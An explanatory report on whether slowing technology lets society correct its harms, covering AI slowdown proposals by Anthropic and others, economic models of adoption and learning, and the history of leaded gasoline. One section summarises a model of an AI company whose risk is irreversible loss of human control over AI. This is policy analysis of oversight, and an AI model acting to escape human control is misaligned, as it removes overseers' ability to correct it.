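# Does slower technological change lead to the correction of its harms?

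## The claim that slower change gives society time to correct harm

New technologies often harm people in ways nobody planned. Societies tend to respond late, with laws, redesigned products or new habits, and in many cases the harm then shrinks. Much of the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI) centers on a lesson people draw from this history, that slower progress would give researchers, companies and governments time to find and fix what goes wrong.

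The claim is that slowing the development or spread of a technology gives safeguards, law or knowledge time to catch up, so that society can correct the technology's harms. This is intuitive and may be correct, and it can be tested against about a century of evidence from technologies such as leaded petrol, cigarettes, cars, refrigerants, medicines and aircraft. In this report, a correction is a change that substantially reduces a known harm. Warnings, studies and promises to do better may lead to a correction, but they do not count as one.

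### Who makes the claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They received 37 replies to 143 emails, so the sample is small, and it includes only signatories. Almost none of the respondents expected a pause. Many wanted a slower pace in general, and one of them could hardly think of a moment in history when a six-month cool-down would not have improved the adoption of a technology. The computer scientist Benjamin Rosman gave a more specific reason. Engineers normally release something, see what goes well and badly, and revise it. With AI he saw a possible future in which people have only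 one chance to get something right, and in that future nobody could rely on correcting the harm afterwards.

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a version of this argument in *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026. The essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, concerns AI systems that increasingly help to build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing the technology to gain time for its "immense implications" would likely be a good thing, if anyone could do it effectively. They want the world to have the option of slowing down so that social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) can keep up. But they warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

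In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time", which companies and governments could use to deal with new risks, improve security and supervise the developers more closely. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, which they believe the world lacks. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They saw competition as the obstacle to slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but none can risk slowing down alone.

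Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but he argues that current models are worth studying. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind for the time: better operations inside laboratories, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and more testing. Nearly all of this is research and engineering by the developers. Amodei also briefly mentions public deliberation about how society should use the technology.

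Others accept this reasoning but dispute how much delay is needed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The limit, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a much more capable new model may not help to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumed six more generations of models before the company loses the power to stop, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He makes clear that six is a guess, but any plausible number gives a short delay. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the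 risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Whether a year or two is long enough depends on whether corrections usually take months or decades.

### Keeping change at the pace of human work

One version of the claim would limit the speed of change to the speed at which people work. If humans continue to do the work, or at least to check and approve it, change cannot go faster than human review. At Anthropic, for example, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, and human code review had become a new bottleneck. Favaro and Clark explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up set the overall pace. The bottleneck is a nuisance for a company in a hurry, but a policy of slowing change would leave it in place because it already acts as a brake.

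Work at a human pace can still let errors through, however. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs had reached users despite the engineers' skill, which gives the company a reason to hand more of the checking to machines. A larger problem is that a reviewer can catch only the harms that are visible at the time of review. Some harms appear long after people first encounter a technology, a delay known as latency. Favaro and Clark make a similar point about medicines when they write that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use", and a careful human reading the file on the day of approval can't learn it either.

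### Why anyone expects time to help

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) state the historical premise most directly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They write that over time "society typically adapts to the risks" of new technologies, and give two British examples, pedestrian road collisions and smoking, both of which rose and later fell.

The paper defines adaptation as reducing the damage from an AI capability without changing who has it or how far it has spread. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to obtain (avoidance), train its staff to recognise such emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less (remedy). None of these measures requires anyone to slow AI down, so the paper gives the slowdown argument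 only limited support, although it does recommend that companies release their most capable systems in stages to give society more time to adapt.

The same paper also gives a reason to think that delay may make regulation harder. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can build systems of a given power, and control at the source becomes harder. A slowdown among a few leading companies does not stop this process, and the number of parties that a later rule must reach may grow while they wait.

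Bernardi and colleagues argue that some adaptation arises spontaneously and some depends on deliberate action. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for example, fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. They concede that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its consequences. These two examples support the prediction that harms eventually decline, but they provide much less evidence about how soon, or about whether harms would have declined sooner if cars or cigarettes had spread more slowly.

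In its strongest form, the claim is that slower change would raise the chance of correcting harm before it becomes irreversible, provided that people use the time. Societies do correct harms, but only as fast as research, law and habit allow. AI is changing faster than that, and some of its harms may be permanent. Martin Wolf argued in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. The difficulty is that the claim depends mostly on people using the time, a condition Amodei states himself.

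### The steps between more time and less harm

Several things have to happen before an extra year reduces any harm. Time passes, someone sees the harm, other people accept the evidence, someone with power decides to act, and someone carries the decision out. The calendar supplies only the passing of time. The correction lag is the time from the first credible evidence of a harm to its correction, and it divides into four steps:

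- Detection: someone connects the first signs with each other and with the technology that causes them.
- Acceptance: the people whose agreement matters come to believe the evidence.
- Decision: someone with the power to act chooses a remedy.
- Implementation: people carry out the remedy, and the harm falls substantially.

In an invented but ordinary case, a builder fits a new ventilation system in a block of 40 flats in January. It works badly, damp collects, and at the start of October a tenant photographs mould on a wall for the first time. The nine months before October are latency, and the correction lag begins with the photograph. A month later a surveyor traces the mould to the fans, which completes detection. The managing agent blames tenants for drying laundry indoors and accepts the surveyor's finding only after four more months and a second survey. The owners take another three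 months to meet and approve the spending, and the contractor then needs two months to replace the fans. The lag is ten months in total, of which finding the technical cause takes one.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar cycle of identifying risks, identifying and assessing possible responses, then implementing them and measuring the results. They place much of the difficulty near the end of the cycle, where people may not share an understanding of what to do, institutions may lack the capacity to do it, and countries may fail to coordinate. Their cycle has no separate stage for acceptance, but it should, because evidence that convinces researchers may not convince manufacturers or ministers.

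Faster detection can also make implementation the slowest step in correcting harm. Anthropic reports that within weeks its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in important systems, and that the bottleneck in cyber defence shifted from finding flaws to patching them. Extra time does not settle who should make the decisions. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes more breathing space for AI companies but argues that companies profiting from a product should not be the only ones to judge its risks.

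### Two older ideas: cultural lag and the dilemma of control

The basic idea behind the slowdown argument comes from the American sociologist William Ogburn's *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). Ogburn argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Tools, machines and other material things often change first, and laws, customs and institutions adjust to them later. He called the interval cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents in the United States. Factory machinery injured growing numbers of workers from about 1870, while the law still required an injured worker to prove the employer's fault. States began to pass lasting workers' compensation laws only around 1910.

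Ogburn's account appears almost unchanged in the AI debate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If the trouble is a difference in speed, either slowing technology or speeding up institutions should help. Ogburn's example gives some reason to prefer speeding up institutions. For most of the forty years in that example, people already knew that machines injured workers, but those workers had little power to change the law.

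David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of how hard early prediction is, Collingridge noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can reverse cheaply if they turn out to be wrong, rather than trying harder to predict effects.

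Advocates of slowing can cite Collingridge in support, since a technology that spreads more slowly can be changed for longer. Sceptics can cite him too, because if people learn about harms only through wide use, a slower spread also delays that learning. Delay helps only if people learn about the harms before the technology becomes entrenched, and early enough for someone to act.

Let *K* be the years until someone identifies the harm, *C* the years that acceptance, decision and implementation then take, and *E* the years until the technology becomes too entrenched to change easily. An easy correction requires *K* + *C* < *E*. Suppose, for illustration, that *K* is 4, *C* is 10 and *E* is 12. The correction then comes two years too late. If the technology spreads half as fast, *E* becomes 24. If knowledge of the harm comes with the passing of years, *K* stays at 4 and the correction arrives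 ten years early. If knowledge comes from use, *K* doubles to 8 and the correction still arrives six years early. But if institutions also take twice as long, *C* grows to 20 and the correction is four years late. Slowing can therefore help even where people learn only from use, but this depends on institutions not slowing down at the same rate.

Technology can also become entrenched quickly. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% within about fifteen months. A company can presumably still change how it writes software, but each month of such growth makes it harder to go back.

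### Three things that slowing might do

"Slowing down gives us time" conflates three effects, which the example of the block of flats helps to distinguish. Suppose the builder fits two flats a month instead of all 40 at once.

When the first mould appears after nine months, only 18 flats have the new fans. The slower schedule has reduced exposure, meaning the number of people or systems that a technology reaches multiplied by how long it reaches them. It does this even if nobody understands the fault. The slower schedule also allows learning, because the fault shows up in the early flats while 22 are still untouched. And it gives institutions a chance to act, since the owners can stop the work before it is finished. But detecting the fault, accepting that it exists and deciding what to do still take eight months. If the builder carries on meanwhile, he fits the fans in another 16 flats, and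 34 of the 40 have the faulty system by the time the owners vote.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes capability restraint (the ability to hold AI development back) from safety progress and from risk evaluation (tracking how dangerous a given development is). A society could become good at restraint while remaining poor at the other two.

Slower spread reduces exposure almost by definition, at least while the slowdown lasts, so historical cases add little evidence on that point. They mainly test whether people learn in the time they gain and whether institutions act on what people have learned, which are both open questions. Economists have formally modeled when it is worth waiting for knowledge, and AI companies have begun to pause some of their own work, but only a record of real harms can show how long each step of a correction took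 and what ended the delay.

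## What economic models say about waiting and learning

Economists who study the timing of a new technology usually imagine a single planner who wants the best outcome for everyone and controls how widely people use the technology. The planner does not know whether the technology is harmful. Wide use brings the benefits sooner, but it may also leave society stuck with a harmful technology.

How long the planner should wait depends largely on how people learn about the technology's harms. Economists call it learning by waiting when people learn as time passes, even if use stays constant, and learning by doing when they learn by using the technology more.

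### When time alone reveals the risk

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning the discovery that it has many harmful uses. Some sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. In the model, the best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually. Sectors where the damage would be small adopt first, and the others wait so that they can avoid the damage if a disaster comes. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none will come, and adoption speeds up.

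Let *μ* be the planner's probability that a disaster lies ahead, and let *a* be the yearly rate at which it arrives if one does. As long as no disaster happens, *μ* falls at the rate *aμ*(1 − *μ*). In one numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster that lies ahead takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The planner should then take about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

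Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and if its benefits will grow for a very long time, a short delay means losing only a small part of them. This result depends on the damage being large. When it is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement favors faster adoption, although gradual adoption is still best.

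The planner in this model learns at the same speed however few sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. With the values for the 2.6% case, their formula implies that no sector adopts for about the first 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Over those years, the planner's probability of disaster still falls from 20% to about 9%. Learning this much before anyone uses the technology is plausible for a flaw that engineers can find in testing, but much less plausible for a harm that comes from how millions of people fit a product into their lives.

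A second assumption, in the main version of the model, where damages exceed benefits, is that the planner acts on the discovery immediately. The planner switches every sector it can back to the old technology, and the others never switch back. The correction lag is therefore either zero or infinite, and the model leaves out acceptance, decision and implementation.

### When only use reveals the risk

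*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) shows how much the case for delay depends on learning by waiting. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that the planner discovers this in the first period equals the rate of adoption the planner allows. The planner therefore learns nothing without adoption, while full adoption reveals the truth.

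Suppose, as an invented example, that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also causes damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and that the planner puts the chance of harm at 35%. The expected damage is 1.05, slightly more than the benefit, so a planner who could not learn would never adopt. Now suppose that adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and that the planner can reverse it. Full adoption still loses 0.05 on average in the first period, but the planner can then stop if AI is harmful and continue if it is harmless. The 65% chance of receiving the full benefit in the second period is worth about 0.59 after a 10% discount, far more than the first-period loss.

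When adoption is irreversible, the same planner cannot stop the damage from whatever has already spread. With these numbers, the planner does best to allow a little under half of full adoption in the first period, which provides some knowledge while limiting the damage if the news is bad. Gans finds more generally that learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious when adoption is irreversible, while it can make a pessimistic planner bolder.

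Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and thinks it works where a product behaves much the same after release as it did in testing. He gives medicines and building codes as examples of areas with such checks. He thinks it works less well where people change their behavior in response to the technology. A social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in the short term and still have broad effects once a whole population uses it.

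This is a good argument against assuming that people learn anything from a pause. It is a weaker argument for fast adoption, because in Gans's model any signal of harm arrives before the planner has to choose again. If a harm takes twenty years to appear, fast adoption exposes everyone long before the first signal. Gans also expects regulators to respond strongly to harms found in real use, because those harms are plainly real. This assumes that people will accept that the harm is real and decide to act on it, which needs separate evidence.

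### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People learn about most real technologies both as use grows and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines these in one model, in which knowledge depends on the scale of the technology and on the date. Either source alone may not be enough. People might watch a small deployment for many years and a large one for a month, and still miss a side effect that appears only when many people use the technology for a long time.

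In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides how fast to scale up a technology, and a regulator sets the rules. The firm cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and perhaps much more. Scaling up is irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can do well with a simple rule, an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have scaled by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap's path as evidence comes in. Amodei's proposed waiting period is also a speed limit, but a fixed one.

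The rule works even though the regulator does not know what the firm knows. The cap restrains a firm that wants to go faster than society would like. A firm that goes slower than the cap has presumably seen something worrying, or expects to learn something by waiting. Since the firm is bolder than society, anything that makes it slow down is also a good reason for society to wait, so the regulator need not make it go faster.

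Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have. They also prove that, if the technology can take only finitely many levels, this is the only such rule that a regulator would still want to follow later. But both results concern how fast a technology should grow. The cap can stop growth but cannot shrink what has already spread, so a technology that proves harmful after it has spread goes on doing harm unless something makes it safe.

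### The correction rate

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider that possibility in a short extension. They let a harmful technology become safe at a rate *λ*(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the scale of the technology and *t* is the date. One can read this correction rate as the chance per year that someone makes the technology safe or brings it under control. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the rate falls or stays the same as the technology grows.

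Suppose the chance of correcting a technology's harms is 20% a year if the technology is small and 10% if it is large. The average wait for a correction is then 5 years for the small technology and 10 years for the large one, and the chance of a correction within five years is about 67% for the small one and 41% for the large one. A regulator who keeps the technology small therefore reduces exposure to the harms and raises the yearly chance of correcting them.

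This is the slowdown argument in mathematical form, but Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the correction rate without explaining it. They say that harms are harder to mitigate at large scale and mention new laws, safety research and vaccines as possible remedies, but they do not model how anyone produces these remedies. The rate depends only on scale and date, so nobody in the model has to persuade a skeptic, win a vote or pay for a replacement. If correction is assumed never to be easier at a larger scale, it follows almost immediately that staying small helps correction, or at least does not hurt it.

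Some evidence supports the assumption. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But light-water reactors were used in nuclear submarines, which led private companies to invest in the same design for civilian power. That design advanced while others lagged, and switching became expensive. Collingridge's dilemma predicts the same pattern.

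But wider use of a technology can also speed up the correction of its harms. A harm that affects one user in ten thousand is much easier to establish among a hundred million users than among twenty thousand, where it would affect about two people. A larger market also means more injured people who can complain, more interested journalists and lawyers, and more money for anyone who sells a safer substitute. Legislators have limited time and may ignore a small problem. If these effects are strong enough, the correction rate rises with scale, at least for a while, and slowing the technology also slows the remedy. Theory can't settle which effects are stronger, so the question requires evidence about how past harms were corrected.

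For AI, one possible source of correction is technical safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The risk in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Each month that a dangerous model operates adds to this risk, as does each step to a more capable model. In the model, slowing down without gaining safety knowledge therefore increases the total risk, because it adds months of operation without reducing the risk from each step.

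Safety research makes a slowdown worthwhile by lowering the danger of every later model. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, an AI company has to halve the danger of its final model almost six times to stay below a monthly ceiling on risk. If it devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months. A rival could overtake it after 30 months. If the research were only half as productive, the company would need more than 34 months, too long to meet the risk ceiling before a rival could overtake it. Gan presents these figures as an illustration because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

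### An example in user-years

The following example is this report's own. It measures exposure in user-years (one person using a product for one year) and assumes that each user-year does the same amount of harm. A product starts with no users and gains *g* million a year, so after *T* years total exposure is ½*gT*² million user-years. In the fast case *g* is 10, and in the slow case it is 2.

| When the correction comes | Fast growth | Slow growth |
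|---|---|---|
| 10 years after launch | 500 million user-years | 100 million user-years |
| When 125 million user-years have made the harm visible | 125 million, after 5 years | 125 million, after 11.2 years |
| 10 years after the harm has become visible | 1,125 million, after 15 years | about 449 million, after 21.2 years |
| Never | no upper limit | no upper limit, but each total comes later |

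If the correction comes on a fixed date, slowing growth to a fifth of its rate also cuts the harm to a fifth. Advocates of buying time usually have this case in mind. If people notice the harm only after a certain amount of use and then fix it immediately, slowing growth does not reduce the total harm, because the same number of user-years passes before anyone notices. The harm is spread over 11 years instead of 5.

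If institutions take ten years to decide what to do after detecting the harm, slower growth again reduces the total harm, because fewer people use the product during the delay. But the delay now accounts for most of the harm. In the fast case, 1,000 million of the 1,125 million user-years come after detection. If institutions decided in about four and a half years instead of ten, the fast total would fall to that of the slow case, in which use grows at a fifth of the speed.

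The slow product takes about 22 years to reach the 500 million user-years that the fast one reaches in 10. If slower growth also stretched the decision lag from 10 years to about 22, the slow product would therefore do as much harm as the fast one. If nobody ever acts, slower growth only postpones the harm.

These sums leave out the product's benefits, which also accumulate with use, and the fact that real products eventually run out of new users. Including either would not change how strongly the result depends on what happens after people notice the harm.

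### Disputed evidence and missing powers

The planners in these models learn about a harm and respond to it. Acemoglu and Lensman include firms that adopt too quickly because they care too little about social damage. The planner can tax them, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. But the firms can't deny that the disaster has happened or hire experts to blame something else. Gans's model of AI adoption has a single planner and no firms, although he notes that in practice policymakers act at a national level and can learn from what happens elsewhere.

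Koh and Sanguanmoo's model comes closest to including a dispute over evidence, since its firm may know things that the regulator does not. But the firm can't change what the regulator knows, because that depends only on scale and date. A real company may withhold its data or pay for studies that confuse the question. In the fast case above, the product has 150 million users at the end of the fifteenth year, and another year of dispute adds 155 million user-years. That is more than all the use it took to reveal the harm.

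The regulators in these models also have whatever powers they need. Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator impose an infinite penalty for breaking the speed limit, and they leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would monitor or enforce it. Gan assumes that the company obeys. A real public body may know about a harm but have no legal power to restrict the product. If nobody else can act either, the correction rate is zero, however slowly the technology spreads, until a legislature or a court provides that power.

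## Leaded gasoline

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful cars, but in high-compression engines the fuel exploded too soon and made a knocking sound. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the company, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knock, and leaded gasoline went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. Lead is a slow, cumulative poison that does most harm to children, and American drivers burned leaded gasoline for more than seventy years. But 27 months after the launch, the seller withdrew it from the market while scientists studied the danger. This episode tests the argument for buying time under very favorable conditions, because the pause came early and several of its supporters had described the danger correctly.

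### The pause of 1925

In October 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who led the service, asked General Motors' partner DuPont whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley answered that the companies had given the question "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985).

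In October 1924, tetraethyl lead killed five workers and severely poisoned 35 others at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey. Workers at two other plants had also died. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places then banned the sale of leaded gasoline.

The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive for General Motors and Standard Oil, stopped sales on 5 May 1925. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reports that the company had distributed about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline by then. That summer Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labor group, calculated that 15 billion gallons would put 50,000 tons of lead on the streets. At that ratio, the gasoline sold before the pause contained about 1,000 tons of lead. By 1973 American cars were emitting that much lead in less than two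 days.

On 20 May, Cumming brought company officials, scientists, health officers and trade unionists to Washington for a one-day conference. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) already contains most of the arguments of the next fifty years. Alice Hamilton, professor of industrial medicine at Harvard, pointed out that a company might control lead inside a factory but nobody could control it across a whole country, and she asked the chemists to find a substitute. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon go 50% further, and argued that only proof of harm should stop its use. Several doctors instead wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling it again.

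The delegates asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts, which reported on 17 January 1926. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline as long as proper regulations governed its use, and sales resumed that year.

### Why the pause corrected nothing

The committee had about seven months. It compared 252 men in Ohio: 77 drivers and 57 garage or filling-station workers who used leaded gasoline, 57 men in similar jobs who did not, and 61 men from two factories with heavy lead dust. Some of the drivers had used the fuel for two years. The study could detect clear cases of lead poisoning, and it did detect slight storage of lead in some of the men. It could not detect a small loss of intelligence in children who breathed street dust throughout their childhood, because the committee examined no children and leaded gasoline had been on sale for less than three years.

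Howell and colleagues knew most of this. They wrote that their deadline had limited them to studying few people for a short time, and that longer use of leaded gasoline might lead to chronic disease. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and wanted Congress to pay for it.

A longer pause would not have solved the problem by itself, because the effects of leaded gasoline's exhaust can't be observed while nobody is breathing it. Gans describes the same difficulty in his model of learning by doing. Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene raised it at the conference when he asked where the clinical data would come from. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, replied that a large experiment could still supply a considerable number of garages while general sales to the public stopped. That would have been a sensible way to study garage workers, but it would have missed the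 children. To find the harm to children, scientists had to follow ordinary people for years after sales resumed, which is roughly what the committee had asked for.

The follow-up that the committee wanted never took place. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who advised the industry, explained in 1928 that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further studies. For the next four decades, Ethyl and General Motors funded and conducted all the studies of tetraethyl lead, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

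The federal government also lacked the power to act on an unfavorable report. Cumming told the conference that no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over substances like tetraethyl lead, even if they proved harmful. Henderson remarked that the government would have had full legal powers if gasoline were a food. Any action would therefore have depended on the states, the cities or the company's promise to stop. New York City kept its ban for more than three years, which spared New Yorkers some exposure, but there is no sign that anyone used those years to study the question.

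Once sales resumed, the additive spread quickly, and by the late 1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop suggesting that Ethyl's fuel was dangerous. Officials were by then less willing to accept that the additive was hazardous than in 1925, when Cumming thought the question serious enough for a national conference.

### Kehoe's rule and the missing comparison

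The principle that harm must be proved before anyone restricts a product is usually associated with Kehoe, although Howard argued for it just as plainly in 1925. The rule had some merit, since modern life depends on many hazardous substances, and most public health experts of the time thought it unfair to ban a useful fuel on suspicion. But it protects the public only if someone independent is looking for the proof, and for forty years Kehoe directed the main laboratory in the field with money from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors.

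Kehoe's method also made the proof very hard to obtain. His early studies compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other workers at the same plant. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and concluded that some lead was natural and therefore not very harmful. Critics objected that the second group had been breathing the same contaminated air. Kehoe eventually accepted this and went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City to find people without industrial exposure. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, which seemed to confirm his view.

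Comparing exposed workers with a supposedly unexposed group understates the damage from lead if both groups carry it. Suppose, for example, that damage rises in proportion to the lead in the body, and that the exposed workers carry 30 units and the others carry 25. The comparison measures only the effect of the 5-unit difference, so it misses five-sixths of the damage to the exposed workers. If everyone carried the same amount, it would detect no damage.

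Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, supplied the missing comparison between modern and pre-industrial lead levels, though he was not studying public health. He had measured the age of the Earth from traces of lead in minerals, which required keeping modern lead out of his samples. He noticed how much of it there was and began to look for places it had not reached. He measured lead in tuna from the deep Pacific, in mummies from before the Iron Age, and in cores of Greenland ice, whose layers he could date. He and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

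Patterson published the argument in 1965. He proposed that scientists call the usual level of lead "typical" and reserve "natural" for the level before human contamination. Kehoe, who reviewed the manuscript, recommended publication because he expected other experts to refute it. According to Patterson, representatives of Ethyl then offered him research money in the hope of results more favorable to the company. He refused, and afterwards lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

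Patterson had shown only that ordinary levels of lead were far from natural, not that they made children ill. But that was enough to invalidate Kehoe's inference that lead was harmless because everyone had it in their bodies. Both men testified at hearings Senator Edward Muskie held in 1966. Kehoe said there was no evidence that tetraethyl lead had endangered public health. Patterson criticized the health authorities for relying on the industry's data.

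The forty-year delay between the pause and Patterson's paper was mostly a failure to detect the harm. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* attributes some of the delay to technical limits, reporting that sensitive instruments for measuring lead became available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But even without Patterson's instruments, researchers could have compared the school results of children near busy roads with those of other children, and someone could have funded scientists whom Ethyl did not pay. Little of the delay came from the harm taking time to appear, since children absorbed lead from the start. Time did help in one way, because an unrelated science matured and gave Patterson, an outsider, the right tools. But a slower spread of leaded gasoline probably would not have brought him to the subject sooner.

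### Catalytic converters and the courts

The first decisive step against leaded gasoline came from concern about other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in emissions such as carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. To comply, General Motors chose the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. General Motors no longer had a stake in the additive, having sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and it announced in 1970 that lead would have to be removed from gasoline.

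In the early 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered gasoline stations to offer unleaded fuel for the new cars that began to appear in 1975. The need to persuade skeptics that leaded exhaust harmed children had delayed action for decades, but this rule could work without persuading them.

The EPA's medical officers worried that engineers might find a substitute for platinum and that lead would then return, so they pushed for a separate rule based on health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes one of the difficulties: the EPA had commissioned a scientific assessment from the National Research Council, but several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. The EPA therefore did not base its own assessment on the resulting 1972 report, which the lead industry used to argue that there was no health concern.

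In December 1973 the agency issued its health rule, which would reduce the average lead content of all gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon within five years. It estimated that removing lead would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. A full-page industry advertisement published during the oil crisis gave a figure of one million.

Ethyl and DuPont sued over the regulation, arguing that no one had been poisoned by lead in the air and that the small effects reported at low doses did not count as harm. A first ruling set the regulation aside as "arbitrary and capricious". In 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the appeals court reversed that ruling and held that action under a precautionary law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The court also let the EPA consider lead from exhaust together with lead people took in from other sources, which answered the old defense that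 no one could attribute a particular injury to gasoline.

The ruling reversed Kehoe's rule in American law on fuel additives. The evidence had improved since 1925, and Congress had also given a public body the power to act on a risk before anyone had fully proved the damage. The companies appealed to the Supreme Court and lost.

### The study of children's teeth

The best-known evidence of harm came after these decisions. The federal government had begun funding research on lead and children around 1970, and the pediatrician and psychiatrist Herbert Needleman used some of that money. Because teeth store lead over years, while blood shows mainly recent exposure, Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-graders in two towns near Boston. They compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. None of the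 children had obvious lead poisoning.

In results published in 1979, the high-lead group had an average IQ of about 102 and the low-lead group nearly 107. Across the whole sample, teachers more often described children with more lead as distractible and disorganized. A gap of less than five points may go unnoticed in one child, but a shift of that size across a population greatly increases the number of children with severe learning difficulties and reduces the number who are exceptionally able.

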